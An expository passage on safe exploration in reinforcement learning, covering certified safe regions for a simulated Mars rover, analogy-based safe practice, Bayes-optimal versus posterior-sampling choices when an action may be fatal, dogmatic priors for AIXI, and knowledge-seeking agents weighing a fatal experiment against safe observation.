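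The rover starts in a few cells that its designers know to be safe. It estimates g at a cell by averaging the readings it has taken within a distance λ, and puts an error margin β on either side of the estimate. If all N nearby readings count equally, the margin is

β = Lλ + (σ/N) · √(1 + N) · √(2 ln((2S/δ) · √(1 + N))).

L is the most that g can change per unit of distance, σ is the noise level of the readings, S is the number of cells, and δ is the tolerated probability that any margin is ever wrong. In one test on a grid of 400 cells, Murali and colleagues set L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. The margin is then 0.33 after one reading and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below 0.08, because some of the readings come from neighbouring cells, where g may differ slightly.

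Subtracting the margin from the estimate gives a lower bound l, and adding it gives an upper bound u. The rover can now certify a cell s that it has never visited, provided that some cell s′ in its safe region satisfies

l(s′) − L · ‖s − s′‖ ≥ h,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two cells. This means that s is safe even if g at s′ is as low as the data allow and falls as fast as it can on the way to s.

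A cell can pass this test and still trap the rover, as when a hollow has a gentle floor but only steep ways out. The algorithm therefore adds a cell only if the rover can enter it from the existing region in one move and return through certified cells. Moldovan and Abbeel's return-path constraint has the same purpose.

The algorithm also keeps a larger region, built with u in place of l, of cells that could still turn out to be safe. The rover looks for certified cells from which one move leads to an uncertified cell in this larger region, drives to the one where g is least certain, takes a reading, and updates both regions. Once the intervals throughout the certified region are narrow enough, it stops exploring for safety and starts to collect reward. It then optimistically values each cell at the upper bound of its reward and plans the best route that stays inside the certified region.

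For example, suppose a rover drives along a straight track where its safety value must stay at or above 0 and changes by at most 1 per metre. The true value is 0.7 at the start and falls by 0.2 per metre, and the rover's lower bound is always 0.2 below it. The lower bound is 0.5 at the start, so the rover can certify the first 0.5 m. At 0.5 m the bound is 0.4, so it can certify the track up to 0.9 m, then 1.22 m, then about 1.48 m. Its steps keep shrinking, and it never gets past 2.5 m, where the lower bound reaches 0. The track is safe up to 3.5 m, but the error margin prevents the rover from certifying the last metre.

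### The proof of safety

Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe cell, however long it runs. They first show that all the error margins are likely to hold at the same time. The grid of 400 cells has 800 margins, one for the reward and one for the safety of each cell. If each has a failure probability of 0.05/800, or one in 16,000, the probability that any of them ever fails is at most 0.05. Covering more cells widens the margins only slightly, because the number of cells appears only inside a logarithm. With 4,000 cells, the margin after one reading would be 0.36 instead of 0.33.

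The rest of the proof is by induction and takes the margins as correct. At the start, the region contains only the cells that the designers know to be safe. Now suppose that every cell in the region is safe at step t − 1. If the algorithm adds a cell s at step t, then s passed the test with the help of some cell s′ in the old region, and

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L · ‖s − s′‖ ≥ l(s′) − L · ‖s − s′‖ ≥ h.

The first inequality holds because g changes by at most L per unit of distance, the second because the true safety of s′ is at least its lower bound, and the last because the new cell passed the test. The new cell is therefore safe, and so is the whole region at step t. Since the rover moves only within the region, it is safe at every step.

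This proof doesn't involve reward, so it holds however optimistic the rover's estimate of a cell's value is. Optimism about reward is therefore harmless inside the region.

The guarantee covers the whole run. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) also requires its agent to have a guarantee for the whole run, because small risks at each step add up.

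Murali and colleagues also guarantee a limit on how much reward the rover misses after it finishes exploring, but this guarantee is much weaker than the one for safety. The rover's policy earns within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of what the best policy restricted to the safe space would earn, where β̄ is the designer's target for the error margin. With their settings, β̄ has to be above 0.08 and γ is 0.99, so the limit is always more than 16. If rewards are at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100.

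### When safety changes faster than expected

The first inequality in the proof depends on L, which the designer has to supply. Suppose safety at the start of the track is 0.5 and the true rate of change is 2 per metre instead of 1. The rover still certifies the next half metre, but the ground may be unsafe from 0.25 m onwards. Safety at the far end may be 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, so if the rover drives half a metre at a time, its first move can be fatal.

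With shorter moves, it would get a warning that the assumed rate is wrong. At 0.1 m, an accurate reading would be 0.3, but the assumed rate implies at least 0.4. However, Murali and colleagues' algorithm takes L as a fixed input and doesn't revise it in response to such readings.

A designer who is unsure could choose a larger L. With L = 2, the rover on the gentler track would first certify 0.25 m and then approach the same 2.5 m limit in smaller steps. But on a grid, a large L can prevent the region from growing at all. If the cells are 1 m apart and L is 1, a lower bound of 0.5 isn't enough to certify even the next cell.

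Experimenters don't always have a good value for L. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) prove a similar theorem but concede that L is hard to estimate for an unknown function. In their experiments they leave it out and certify decisions directly from the confidence intervals. Murali and colleagues took L = 0.08 from their randomly generated grid and used the same value on real terrain data from Mars. Their simulated rover never entered an unsafe cell there, while an older method did so once. That is encouraging, but the theorem applies to this run only if the steepness of the terrain changes at a rate of at most 0.08.

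### Using the goal to choose what to test

Murali and colleagues' rover explores by going wherever safety is least certain, even if there is nothing valuable nearby. Optimism about reward can make this search more efficient. Turchetta and colleagues designed an add-on for algorithms that don't account for safety. The original algorithm proposes a decision that could still turn out to be safe. If the add-on has already certified it as safe, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the agent tests certified decisions that could help show whether the proposal is safe. It continues until the add-on certifies the proposal or rules it out, in which case the algorithm proposes another. In simulated trips across Mars, this method found a first safe path with 30% of the samples that an undirected method needed.

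Roderick and colleagues apply the same idea in a harder setting, where the agent doesn't know where its actions lead and the results are partly random. Their example is Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two towers in 1974. Someone planning such a walk would practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground. The agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but it also has to avoid situations in which only dangerous actions remain, as when a walker has lost her balance and is going to fall but isn't yet hurt.

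The designer gives the agent a set of analogies. Each one pairs an action in one state with an action in another, matches their outcomes, and limits the total difference between the probabilities of matched outcomes to Δ. Moving forward on the practice rope corresponds to moving forward at the same point on the real one, and if the ropes behave identically, Δ is 0. If the agent knows the outcome probabilities on the practice rope to within a total error of e, it knows those on the real rope to within e + Δ.

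But the agent can't take a step on the real rope until it knows every state the step could lead to, and no finite amount of practice proves that an outcome is impossible. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that every outcome has a probability of either zero or at least τ, and that the agent knows τ. If τ is 0.1, the agent can treat an outcome that has never occurred as impossible once the total error is below τ/2, or 0.05.

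After n trials, the error for an action is

e = √(2[ln(2^S − 2) − ln δ′]/n),

where S is now the number of states and δ′ is the probability that this particular interval is wrong. With 20 states and δ′ = 0.001, the agent needs about 16,600 trials of a practice action if Δ is 0. If Δ is 0.025, it needs about 66,500. Rare dangers require far more practice. With τ = 0.001 and identical ropes, the figure is 166 million.

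To decide what to practise, the agent finds an optimistic policy, as in Strehl and Littman's interval method, and then lists every state and action the policy would involve. If all of them are in the known-safe set, the agent follows the policy. If not, it looks at the first action that would take it outside the set.

To certify that action, the agent has to know where it could lead and how to get back. It searches outwards from the action one move at a time. When it finds an action whose outcomes it doesn't know well enough, it practises similar actions inside the safe set. If the search ends without finding anything useful to practise, the agent marks the original action as unsafe and plans a new route without it. The optimistic plan determines which safe experiments are worth doing, but it can't send the agent outside the safe set.

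Roderick and colleagues proved that, with high probability, their agent never takes a dangerous action and makes only a limited number of significantly suboptimal choices. They also tested it in two simulations, a grid with five islands surrounded by dangerous cells and a platform game where jumping off an edge doomed the player. None of the safe algorithms reached an unsafe state in either simulation.

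| Algorithm without a safety constraint | Unsafe states, grid | Unsafe states, game |
|---|---|---|
| Strehl and Littman's interval method | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy (sometimes acts at random) | 915 | 768 |

These are averages, and all three algorithms had access to the same analogies. The interval method is optimistic, yet it was less dangerous than random exploration because it explored only where it expected to find a good route. R-MAX, which explores everything, did much worse on the grid. Directed optimism therefore reduces the danger, but 85 falls instead of 915 is little improvement when a single fall is fatal.

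### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy has sketched a more general scheme, the "expanding safety envelope", that doesn't require a safety measurement or a distance between states. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the world, and each hypothesis labels some actions in each state as safe. An action can be labeled safe only if taking it doesn't reduce the best long-run average reward the agent can still get. In every state, at least one of the actions labeled safe must also be optimal for a sufficiently patient agent.

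At first, the agent chooses at random among the actions that are safe under all its hypotheses. The scheme fails if the agent reaches a state with no such action. Otherwise the agent eventually settles in some part of the world and learns how its actions work there. This may rule out some hypotheses, and any action that was unsafe only under those hypotheses becomes available. The agent repeats the process with the larger set of actions until it has found enough of them for an optimal policy or can make no further progress.

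The earlier lever and gauge example shows how this works. In the good world, both the lever and the familiar action are safe, because the agent can take the familiar action now and still pull the lever later. In the bad world, only the familiar action is safe, so the agent starts with it and watches the gauge. Once the readings have ruled out the bad world, the agent may pull the lever. Without a gauge, it never does. This sketch assumes that the agent learns the probabilities exactly. With a finite number of readings, a small chance of error would remain.

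This notion of safety allows some one-way trips. In the ski example, a skier was better off in the valley with a hut than on the slopes. Under Kosoy's definition, she may go there for good if she knows about the hut, but under a return-path rule she may not. Roderick and colleagues call such a place a true safe island and have a practical reason for excluding it. There are also false safe islands, which have a safe way out that the agent hasn't established is safe and may be unable to verify from the island. An agent that entered one could be stuck with poor rewards forever. To tell the two apart, the agent might have to check every way out, which could take a great deal of work.

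Kosoy argues that a computer can feasibly check whether her scheme will succeed for a given set of labelled hypotheses. For priors with traps in general, even checking whether the prior is learnable is NP-hard, so that check is likely to become impractical as the problem grows. She leaves open what regret bounds the scheme would have and, when it doesn't work for all the hypotheses, how to find the most probable set for which it does.

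She concludes from this that, more generally, an agent should be optimistic when resolving its uncertainty would lose little reward and pessimistic when it would lose a lot. Optimism therefore suits slot machines but not the lever. The principle also covers quasi-traps, such as the pit that takes 1,000 steps to leave, and Kosoy expects that an agent that was careful around such pits could have much better regret bounds.

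She presents the principle as a possible approximation to Bayes-optimal choice, but the two can lead to different actions. If the lever had only a 1% chance of being fatal, a Bayes-optimal agent would pull it, but a strictly pessimistic one would not. The agent also has to know which uncertainties are high-stakes. If a poisonous berry is safe under all the agent's hypotheses, the scheme allows the agent to eat it.

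### What the designer must already know

All these methods need a safe place to start. Turchetta and colleagues point out that without one, the agent may fail at its first step, and that if safety has no regularity, the agent can learn whether a decision is safe only by trying it. This is the two-world problem again, and pessimism alone doesn't solve it.

The analogy method also needs a rich enough starting set. Whenever the agent could safely extend its known-safe set, that set must already contain something similar to each new action needed to get back. An agent that starts with a practice rope can meet this condition, but one that starts on an empty platform can't, so it never crosses. Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may seem strict, but argue that an agent can't be sure of finding the best safe policy if it may be unable to certify as safe the states that the policy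 visits.

The error margins have to be right as well. Murali and colleagues assume that the noise in the readings averages to zero. If the rover's slope sensor always reads 3° too low, a limit of 29° allows slopes of 32°, and repeating the measurement doesn't correct the error.

Wide margins slow exploration, so experimenters are tempted to narrow them. Turchetta and colleagues used three standard deviations in their experiments instead of the value their theorem requires, and report that this is safe in practice. But if the errors were Gaussian and independent, there would be about a 42% chance that at least one of 400 such lower bounds was above the true value. They also added a separate safety margin by setting the slope limit for their simulated rover at 25°, although it could climb 30°.

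Even when all the assumptions hold, the agent may never reach some safe places. In Murali and colleagues' test on Mars, the slope limit was 29° and the error margin could not fall below 0.08. The rover therefore can't certify new ground using any cell whose slope it estimates at more than about 25°.

Pessimism about safety can cut off a whole region. Suppose that the only way to a rich plain is across a ridge where safety is 0.1, just above the threshold of 0. If the rover's lower bound on safety is 0.2 below the true value, the bound is −0.1 on the ridge, so the rover never crosses. If the plain gives a reward of 1 per step and the near side gives 0.5, the rover loses 50 in discounted return with γ = 0.99.

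Turchetta and colleagues' guarantee doesn't count this loss because it compares their agent with the best result in the region the agent could certify as safe from its starting set. More precise measurements or information from a distance could let the rover certify the ridge too. Turchetta and colleagues tuned their model of each site with 1,000 noisy measurements from random points on the map, and they suggest such measurements could come from satellite images. A rover with these images could learn something about the ridge before driving onto it.

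## Bayes-optimal choice and posterior sampling when death is one of the hypotheses

The cautious rules for the rover and the tightrope walker forbid an uncertified action whether its chance of disaster is 1% or 99%. An optimistic learner would try the action in both cases. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it as evidence comes in, so it can distinguish the two cases. Whether it acts differently in them depends on how it uses those probabilities to choose an action.

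### One lever and three rules

Suppose the learner believes there is a 90% chance that the lever kills and a 10% chance that it gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The familiar action still gives 0.5 per step, death gives 0 and γ is 0.99.

An optimistic agent pulls at once, because the good world is still possible. It gets 100 with probability 10%, so its expected return is 10.

A Bayes-optimal agent compares that 10 with the 50 it can get from the familiar action, and chooses the familiar action. That action gives the same reward in both worlds, so taking it reveals nothing about the lever. The agent therefore faces the same comparison at every later step and never pulls the lever.

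An agent using posterior sampling draws the good world with probability 0.1. When it does, it acts as if that world were certain and pulls. Otherwise it takes the familiar action until the next draw, which comes from the same beliefs because the agent has learned nothing. On average it pulls at the tenth draw, and the chance that it still hasn't pulled after 44 draws is about 1%. It eventually pulls with probability 1, and the pull kills it with probability 0.9.

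| Rule | When it pulls | Expected discounted reward | Chance of dying in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | At once | 10 | 90% |
| Posterior sampling, new draw every step | At the tenth step, on average | 13.3 | 90% |
| Posterior sampling, new draw every 100 steps | After 900 steps, on average | 44 | 90% |
| Bayes-optimal choice | Never | 50 | 0% |

The slower sampler scores much better than the faster one only because it dies later, and discounting shrinks that loss. Cohen and colleagues describe a version of posterior sampling for general environments in which the agent follows each draw for longer than the one before. They say it learns successfully because evidence never drives the probability of the true world to zero, so the agent draws that world infinitely often and becomes thoroughly familiar with the best policy. But in the bad world, the false hypothesis that the lever is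 good also keeps its 10% probability, because only pulling the lever can refute it.

### Acting on a single draw

Posterior sampling uses the 90% only to decide how often to plan for each world. Once it has drawn the good world, it plans as if the lever were certainly safe. A disappointing pull on a slot machine corrects the beliefs before the next draw, but a fatal pull of the lever kills the agent before it can draw again.

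As with the optimist, the sampler's choices do not depend on how bad death is. If death gives a reward of −30 per step, a pull is worth −26.9 per step on average instead of 0.1. But the best action in each world stays the same, so the sampler still pulls with probability 0.1 at each draw.

Posterior sampling does better than optimism when the good world is very unlikely and the agent makes few draws. If the good world has a probability of one in a thousand and the agent makes ten draws in its life, it has about a 1% chance of ever pulling the lever, whereas an optimist pulls it immediately. But this advantage disappears when there are many levers. Suppose there are a hundred, each with an independent 1% chance of being good and otherwise fatal. A single draw then contains at least one good lever 63% of the time, so the sampler pulls a lever after 1.6 draws on average, and that lever is fatal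 99% of the time.

Designers can also draw many models and use them to check whether a plan is safe, which avoids staking everything on one draw.

### What a safe test is worth

The Bayes-optimal agent in the table survives, but it loses out if the lever is good. Suppose someone offers it a test that reveals the truth without any danger. There is a 10% chance that the test shows the lever to be good, and the agent then gets 1 per step. Otherwise it stays with 0.5. Its expected reward with the test is

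0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

per step, compared with 0.5 without it. The test is therefore worth up to 0.05 per step, or 5 in total with γ = 0.99. If the agent has to give up its reward while it runs the test, it should accept a test that takes nine steps but refuse one that takes ten.

Neither of the other rules would pay anything for this test. An optimist plans for the world where the lever is good, and a posterior sampler plans for whichever world it has drawn. In both plans the agent already knows what the test would show, so the result has no value. (An agent that wanted information for its own sake would value the test, but it might equally well pull the lever to find out.)

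An imperfect test can be worth much less than its accuracy suggests. The gauge from the earlier example reads "danger" with probability 80% in the bad world and 20% in the good one. One favourable reading raises the agent's belief in the good world from 10% to 31%, which isn't enough to make it pull. If it had to decide after one reading, it would refuse whatever the gauge showed, so the reading would be worth nothing. Two favourable readings raise the belief to 64%. This happens 10% of the time, so a pair of readings is worth 0.1 × (0.64 − 0.5), or 0.014 per step.

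The agent's caution also depends on how bad death is. If death has probability q and a reward of −30 per step, a pull is worth (1 − q) − 30q, or 1 − 31q, per step, which exceeds 0.5 only if q is below about 1.6%. If the reward for death is 0 instead, the agent accepts any risk below 50%. Bayes-optimal choice therefore does not guarantee survival, and the designer determines how much risk the agent will take by setting the reward for death.

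A worse death makes the test more valuable only if the agent would pull the lever without testing. At a 90% risk, the agent would leave the lever alone without a test, so the test is worth 0.05 per step even if death has a reward of −30. At a 1% risk, the agent would pull the lever without a test, and the test is worth 0.005 per step if death has a reward of 0 and 0.305 if the reward is −30.

### An agent that stops exploring for good

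In the lever example, the agent never explores at all. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent that should explore early and later give up forever. It has two buttons. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays nothing until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or else it never pays. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and each starting step i a probability of

1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)),

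which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2, and so on. The discount factor is 0.9, and a value of 1 means the maximum reward forever.

An agent that always presses the first button gets a value of 0.5. If it instead tries the second button at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of receiving 1 forever. If the button doesn't pay, the agent loses one step's reward and can go back to the first button, which leaves it with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The try is worth

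0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

so an agent that never explores is not Bayes-optimal.

Now suppose the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. All the later ones together had a prior probability of only 1/204, so the agent's belief in "never" rises to 102/103. Even if the button were certain to give a reward on the next try in every other remaining world, that try would be worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5. Pressing the first button gives no information about the second, so the agent's beliefs don't change and it never tries the second button again. Cohen and colleagues don't work out the full Bayes-optimal policy, but by the same calculation a single failure at step 9 or later would end exploration.

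If the button starts paying at step 1,000, this agent misses half the available reward forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

A failed try in this example loses only one step's reward, so a try is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above about 9%. If a failed try killed the agent, the chance would have to be above 50%. The probability that the button has started giving rewards by step n is ½(1 − 1/(n + 2)), which never reaches 50%, so in that case a Bayes-optimal agent would never press the button, however long it lived.

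### Priors that no experience corrects

All these answers depend on the probabilities assumed at the start. If the 90% was a mistake and the lever is harmless, the Bayes-optimal agent will never find out, just as the gambler who underestimated machine B never pulled it again.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how severe this problem can be. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so AIXI's prior does too. For an agent that only predicts a sequence, the choice of language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts.

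A "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. For a computable policy, such as doing nothing, the prior gives weight 1/2 to a world that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. The ordinary mixture gets weight ε/2. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any deviation means zero reward forever.

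As long as the agent follows the policy, both parts of its prior predict the same observations, so no observation can shift its belief from one to the other. Deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, so the agent keeps doing nothing as long as it expects that to earn more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if another policy would earn 0.9. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent predicts a sequence of bits, and the dogma is a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random.

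The agent's predictions about the policy it follows still become accurate, and its beliefs stay wrong only about what it never does.

Leike and Hutter also showed, by changing the prior instead of the agent, that an agent is Bayes-optimal only relative to a prior. Whatever AIXI's first action is, there is another prior under which that action almost certainly leads to hell and any other leads to heaven. Someone who held that prior would consider AIXI one of the worst possible agents.

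The objection that nobody would choose such a prior is hard to make precise. Leike and Hutter call these priors unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find a distribution over programming languages that stays the same when languages simulate one another, but found that none exists. Requiring the chosen language to simulate an ordinary one with few extra bits doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior either, since for ε = 0.01 the simulation takes only seven.

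Experience corrects a bad prior in ergodic MDPs, where every policy eventually reaches every state. In these MDPs, a Bayes-optimal agent becomes strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows without limit. But ergodic MDPs have no traps. When the experiment that would correct the prior is fatal under one of the agent's hypotheses, the agent has a good reason to avoid it.

A designer could force the agent to explore more, as in BayesExp, one of the agents that obey the "Try Everything" lemma. But according to Leike and Hutter, BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A person who knows that the dogma is false can more safely override the agent once. A reward after that deviation would refute the hypothesis that every deviation leads immediately to hell.

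### Planning for everything the agent might learn

A Bayes-optimal agent also has to foresee how each possible observation would change its beliefs and its later actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for the best achievable value. For a plan of m steps, it amounts to

V* = max(a₁) Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) P(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) · R(e₁…eₘ).

Here each a is an action, each e is what the agent observes after that action, including the reward, P is the probability of the observations under the agent's beliefs, and R is the discounted total reward. The agent maximizes over actions because it can choose them, and averages over observations because it can't.

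With only two actions and two possible observations, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so ten steps give about a million. With γ = 0.99, an agent has to look 459 steps ahead to account for all but 1% of the value, which gives about 10²⁷⁶ histories.

If the agent knows its MDP, it can avoid this explosion by treating all histories that end in the same state alike. A learner can't always do this, because two such histories can leave it with different beliefs, and the best action may then differ. The lever problem was easy to solve because it has just two hypotheses, and a single pull distinguishes them. AIXI is not computable. A program can approximate a nearly optimal version by producing answers that eventually settle on the right one, but it can't in general determine when they have settled.

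Hutter also proposed a computable variant of AIXI that chooses among policies for which it has found a short enough proof that they don't overestimate their own reward. Leike constructed a prior under which, if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, this agent finds no such proof for any policy and so has none to choose from.

Posterior sampling is popular partly because it avoids most of the computation that Bayes-optimal planning requires. It draws one MDP at a time from the posterior and solves it, without calculating how future observations would change the posterior. As a result, it plans without considering the hypothesis it did not draw or the value of testing which hypothesis is true.

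Other shortcuts can reintroduce the danger less obviously. If death carries a penalty of 30 per step and has a probability of 2%, a Bayes-optimal agent won't pull the lever, but an agent that discards every hypothesis with a probability below 5% to save effort will. An agent that plans only ten steps ahead will prefer a lever that gives a reward of 0.6 per step for twenty steps and then kills it.

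### What survivors come to believe

A learner with a sensible prior and perfect planning can still become steadily more confident that it is safe when it isn't. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares a risky world with a safe twin, which gives the same observations but never kills the agent. Each time the agent survives a step that could have killed it in the risky world, the safe twin becomes more probable relative to the risky world, and only the agent's own death would be evidence the other way.

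For example, suppose an action pays 1 per step, and the agent gives equal probability to a world where the action is harmless and one where it kills the agent 2% of the time. The action is worth 100 in the first world and about 34 in the second, so it is worth 67 on average, and the agent prefers it to the familiar action. After surviving a hundred steps, the agent believes there is only a 12% chance that it is in the risky world. If it is in the risky world, it had only a 13% chance of surviving this long, and an agent that knew the truth would have taken the familiar action from the start.

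The agent has reasoned correctly. If 100 such agents start in each world, all 100 survive in the safe world and about 13 in the risky one. The risky world therefore accounts for 12% of the survivors, which matches the probability they assign to it. But the 13 can't tell that they are in the risky world, and each further step they survive makes them more confident that they are in the safe one. Martin and colleagues proved that in a computable risky world, AIXI's estimate of the chance that its next action will kill it tends to zero, whatever the true chance is.

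That growing confidence applies only to the actions the agent takes. In their cliff example, one action is always safe and the other is always fatal. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence about jumping and keeps believing that the jump might kill it. It comes to expect that it will live forever without concluding that it is immortal. The agent with the lever similarly keeps its 90% belief as long as it stays away. Agents that repeat a slightly dangerous action are the ones at risk, and records of other agents could help them. If the action never kills anyone under the safe twin, a single recorded death is enough to refute that twin.

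Martin and colleagues also found a hazard in how some of these agents represent death. In AIXI's models, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. They proved that a value-maximizing agent then behaves as though death were a state with a reward of 0. If rewards range from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward, which normally doesn't change an agent's choices, death still has a reward of 0 and becomes the best possible outcome.

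In the lever example, the familiar action would then give a reward of −0.5 per step, while pulling the lever would have a value of 0 in both worlds, so even a Bayes-optimal agent would pull it immediately. The designer can prevent this by including death as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others.

### Wrong assumptions in practice

Agents based on neural networks need a prior over thousands or millions of network weights, and designers can hardly translate knowledge about levers into such a prior. Designers also have to choose a likelihood, the assumed distribution of the data under each hypothesis. Van der Vaart and colleagues found that the usual Gaussian prior fits poorly, and they tested alternatives. Replacing it with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, took a single line of code and significantly improved the scores of posterior-sampling agents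 in small versions of Atari games. A prior that they fitted to networks trained on other tasks improved the scores again. Useful prior knowledge can therefore transfer between tasks, at least among games.

The likelihood was harder to fix. Designers usually assume that the errors in a network's value estimates follow a normal distribution. Van der Vaart and colleagues tested this in 19 environments. In all of them, the errors differed significantly from both a normal and a logistic distribution, and their shape varied between environments. Agents given a likelihood fitted to a trained agent's errors did much worse than agents with an improved prior alone, and learned nothing in one game. The researchers had expected this, because the likelihood also determines how the network trains, and a realistic one can make training unstable.

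In ordinary problems, the influence of a wrong prior usually fades as data accumulate, but a wrong likelihood can leave an agent with wrong beliefs however much data it collects. Posterior sampling then no longer chooses actions in proportion to their chance of being best, and an optimist's upper bounds are wrong too.

These experiments used games that restart, so a bad assumption lowered the score and the agent played on. Understating uncertainty improved the agents' scores, but it would be dangerous where states can be fatal. The researchers "cooled" the agents' beliefs by raising the probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them, which makes likely hypotheses even likelier. Squaring the probabilities would turn a 2% chance of death into about 0.04%. If death meant a loss of 30 per step, the Bayes-optimal agent would then pull a lever that it had been right to refuse. However, cooling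 would make a posterior sampler that is 90% sure of death safer, because its chance of pulling the lever at each draw would fall from 10% to about 1.2%.

The harm from a wrong prior also depends on whether it overstates or understates the risk. If death again gives a reward of −30 per step, an agent that believes the risk is 10% when it is really 1% refuses the lever and gets 50 instead of an expected 69. If the true risk is 10% and the agent believes it is 1%, it pulls the lever, expecting 69, and gets −210 on average.

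## Agents that seek only information

A Bayes-optimal agent gives up reward to run a safe test only if the result might help it earn more reward later. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent that ignores reward and tries only to explore its world as well as possible. It doesn't have to assume the best about an untried action, because learning that the action is useless also counts as a success. But death ends all learning, so even an agent that attaches no penalty to death has a reason to stay alive.

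### Surprise and information

Orseau's original agent seeks observations that it considers improbable. In the notation of Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, one form of it receives a utility of

−log ξ(e)

for an observation e, where ξ(e) is the probability of e averaged over the agent's hypotheses. With logarithms to base 2, an observation with a probability of 1/2 is worth 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/8 is worth 3 bits. This is the entropy-seeking agent.

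If nothing in the world happens by chance, surprise and information are the same thing. Suppose an agent has eight equally likely hypotheses, each of which predicts exactly what will happen next, and it observes something that only two of them predict. The observation had a probability of 1/4, so its surprise is 2 bits. It eliminates six hypotheses, which reduces the agent's uncertainty by 2 bits, from 3 to 1.

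Chance breaks this connection. A fair coin is worth 1 bit of surprise per toss forever, although the agent learns nothing from it. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore defined an agent that maximizes expected information gain instead. If w(ν) is the agent's belief in hypothesis ν before an observation and w′(ν) is its belief afterwards, the information gain is

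IG = Σ w′(ν) log₂(w′(ν)/w(ν)),

where the sum is over all hypotheses. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces agents that maximize this quantity back to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995.

The lever and gauge from earlier show the difference between the two agents. The agent gives equal probability to the good world and the bad one, and the gauge is right 80% of the time. A reading of "danger" raises its belief in the bad world from 50% to 80%, so the gain is

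0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits.

The entropy-seeking agent values the same reading at 1 bit, of which 0.72 is noise. Once the agent knows for certain which world it is in, further readings provide no information gain, but it still values them at 0.72 bits each on average, so it could keep reading the gauge indefinitely.

Aslanides and colleagues instead define the gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. This agrees with the formula above on average, but not for every observation. If the agent is 90% sure that the lever is fatal, a favourable reading makes it less certain and raises its entropy from 0.47 to 0.89 bits. The gain is then about −0.42 bits by their definition and 0.24 bits by the formula above. Averaged over both possible readings, each definition gives about 0.10 bits.

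*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal, by their own measures of value, in all deterministic computable environments. But a knowledge-seeking agent can be asymptotically optimal even when stuck in a trap it cannot escape. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter separately made the more interesting claim that their agent avoids actions that lead to such traps.

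### Leaving the fatal experiment until last

The reasoning is that a trapped agent has little left to observe, so an agent that seeks only information has a reason to avoid traps. How long this protects the agent depends on what else there is to learn.

Suppose the agent is a probe orbiting a planet. Each photograph of the surface takes one step and yields 0.1 bits of information. The probe can also dive into the clouds, which yields 1 bit by answering a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, just before the probe burns up.

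If the probe has 20 steps, diving at once yields 1 bit in total and never diving yields 2. The best plan is to take 19 photographs and dive on the last step, for 1.9 + 1 = 2.9 bits. The agent avoids the trap until the last step and then enters it deliberately, because staying out would yield only one more photograph, or 0.1 bits.

A probe that always plans for the next 20 steps, however long it has been flying, would instead keep postponing the dive. Its best plan would always put the dive at the end, and each new plan would end later than the previous one. It wouldn't dive until the photographs stopped yielding information.

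With no last step and a discount factor of 0.95, the probe compares diving now, which is worth 1 bit, with taking one more photograph first. If the photograph yields s bits, waiting is worth s + 0.95 × 1 bits, so the probe waits as long as s is above 0.05. If photographs yielded 0.1 bits forever, it would never dive.

But the photographs can't yield 0.1 bits each forever if the probe started with finite uncertainty. Suppose each photograph yields 1% less than the one before, so that together they would yield 10 bits. The yield falls below 0.05 bits after 69 photographs, and the probe dives after gathering only half of what it could have learned safely. A probe with a higher discount factor, 0.99, takes 230 photographs and gathers about 9 of the 10 bits before it dives.

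So whether the agent avoids the trap depends on how much it discounts future information, as well as on its drive to get information. Discounting makes it give up 5 bits of safe but slow information to get 1 bit sooner.

### Which risks an information-seeker prefers

The dive is certain to be fatal, whereas an agent that pulls an untried lever may survive finding out whether it is fatal. Suppose safe experiments will yield 0.1 bits per step for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.95, they are worth 2 bits if the agent never pulls the lever. If it pulls the lever and survives, they are worth 1.9 bits, because they start one step later.

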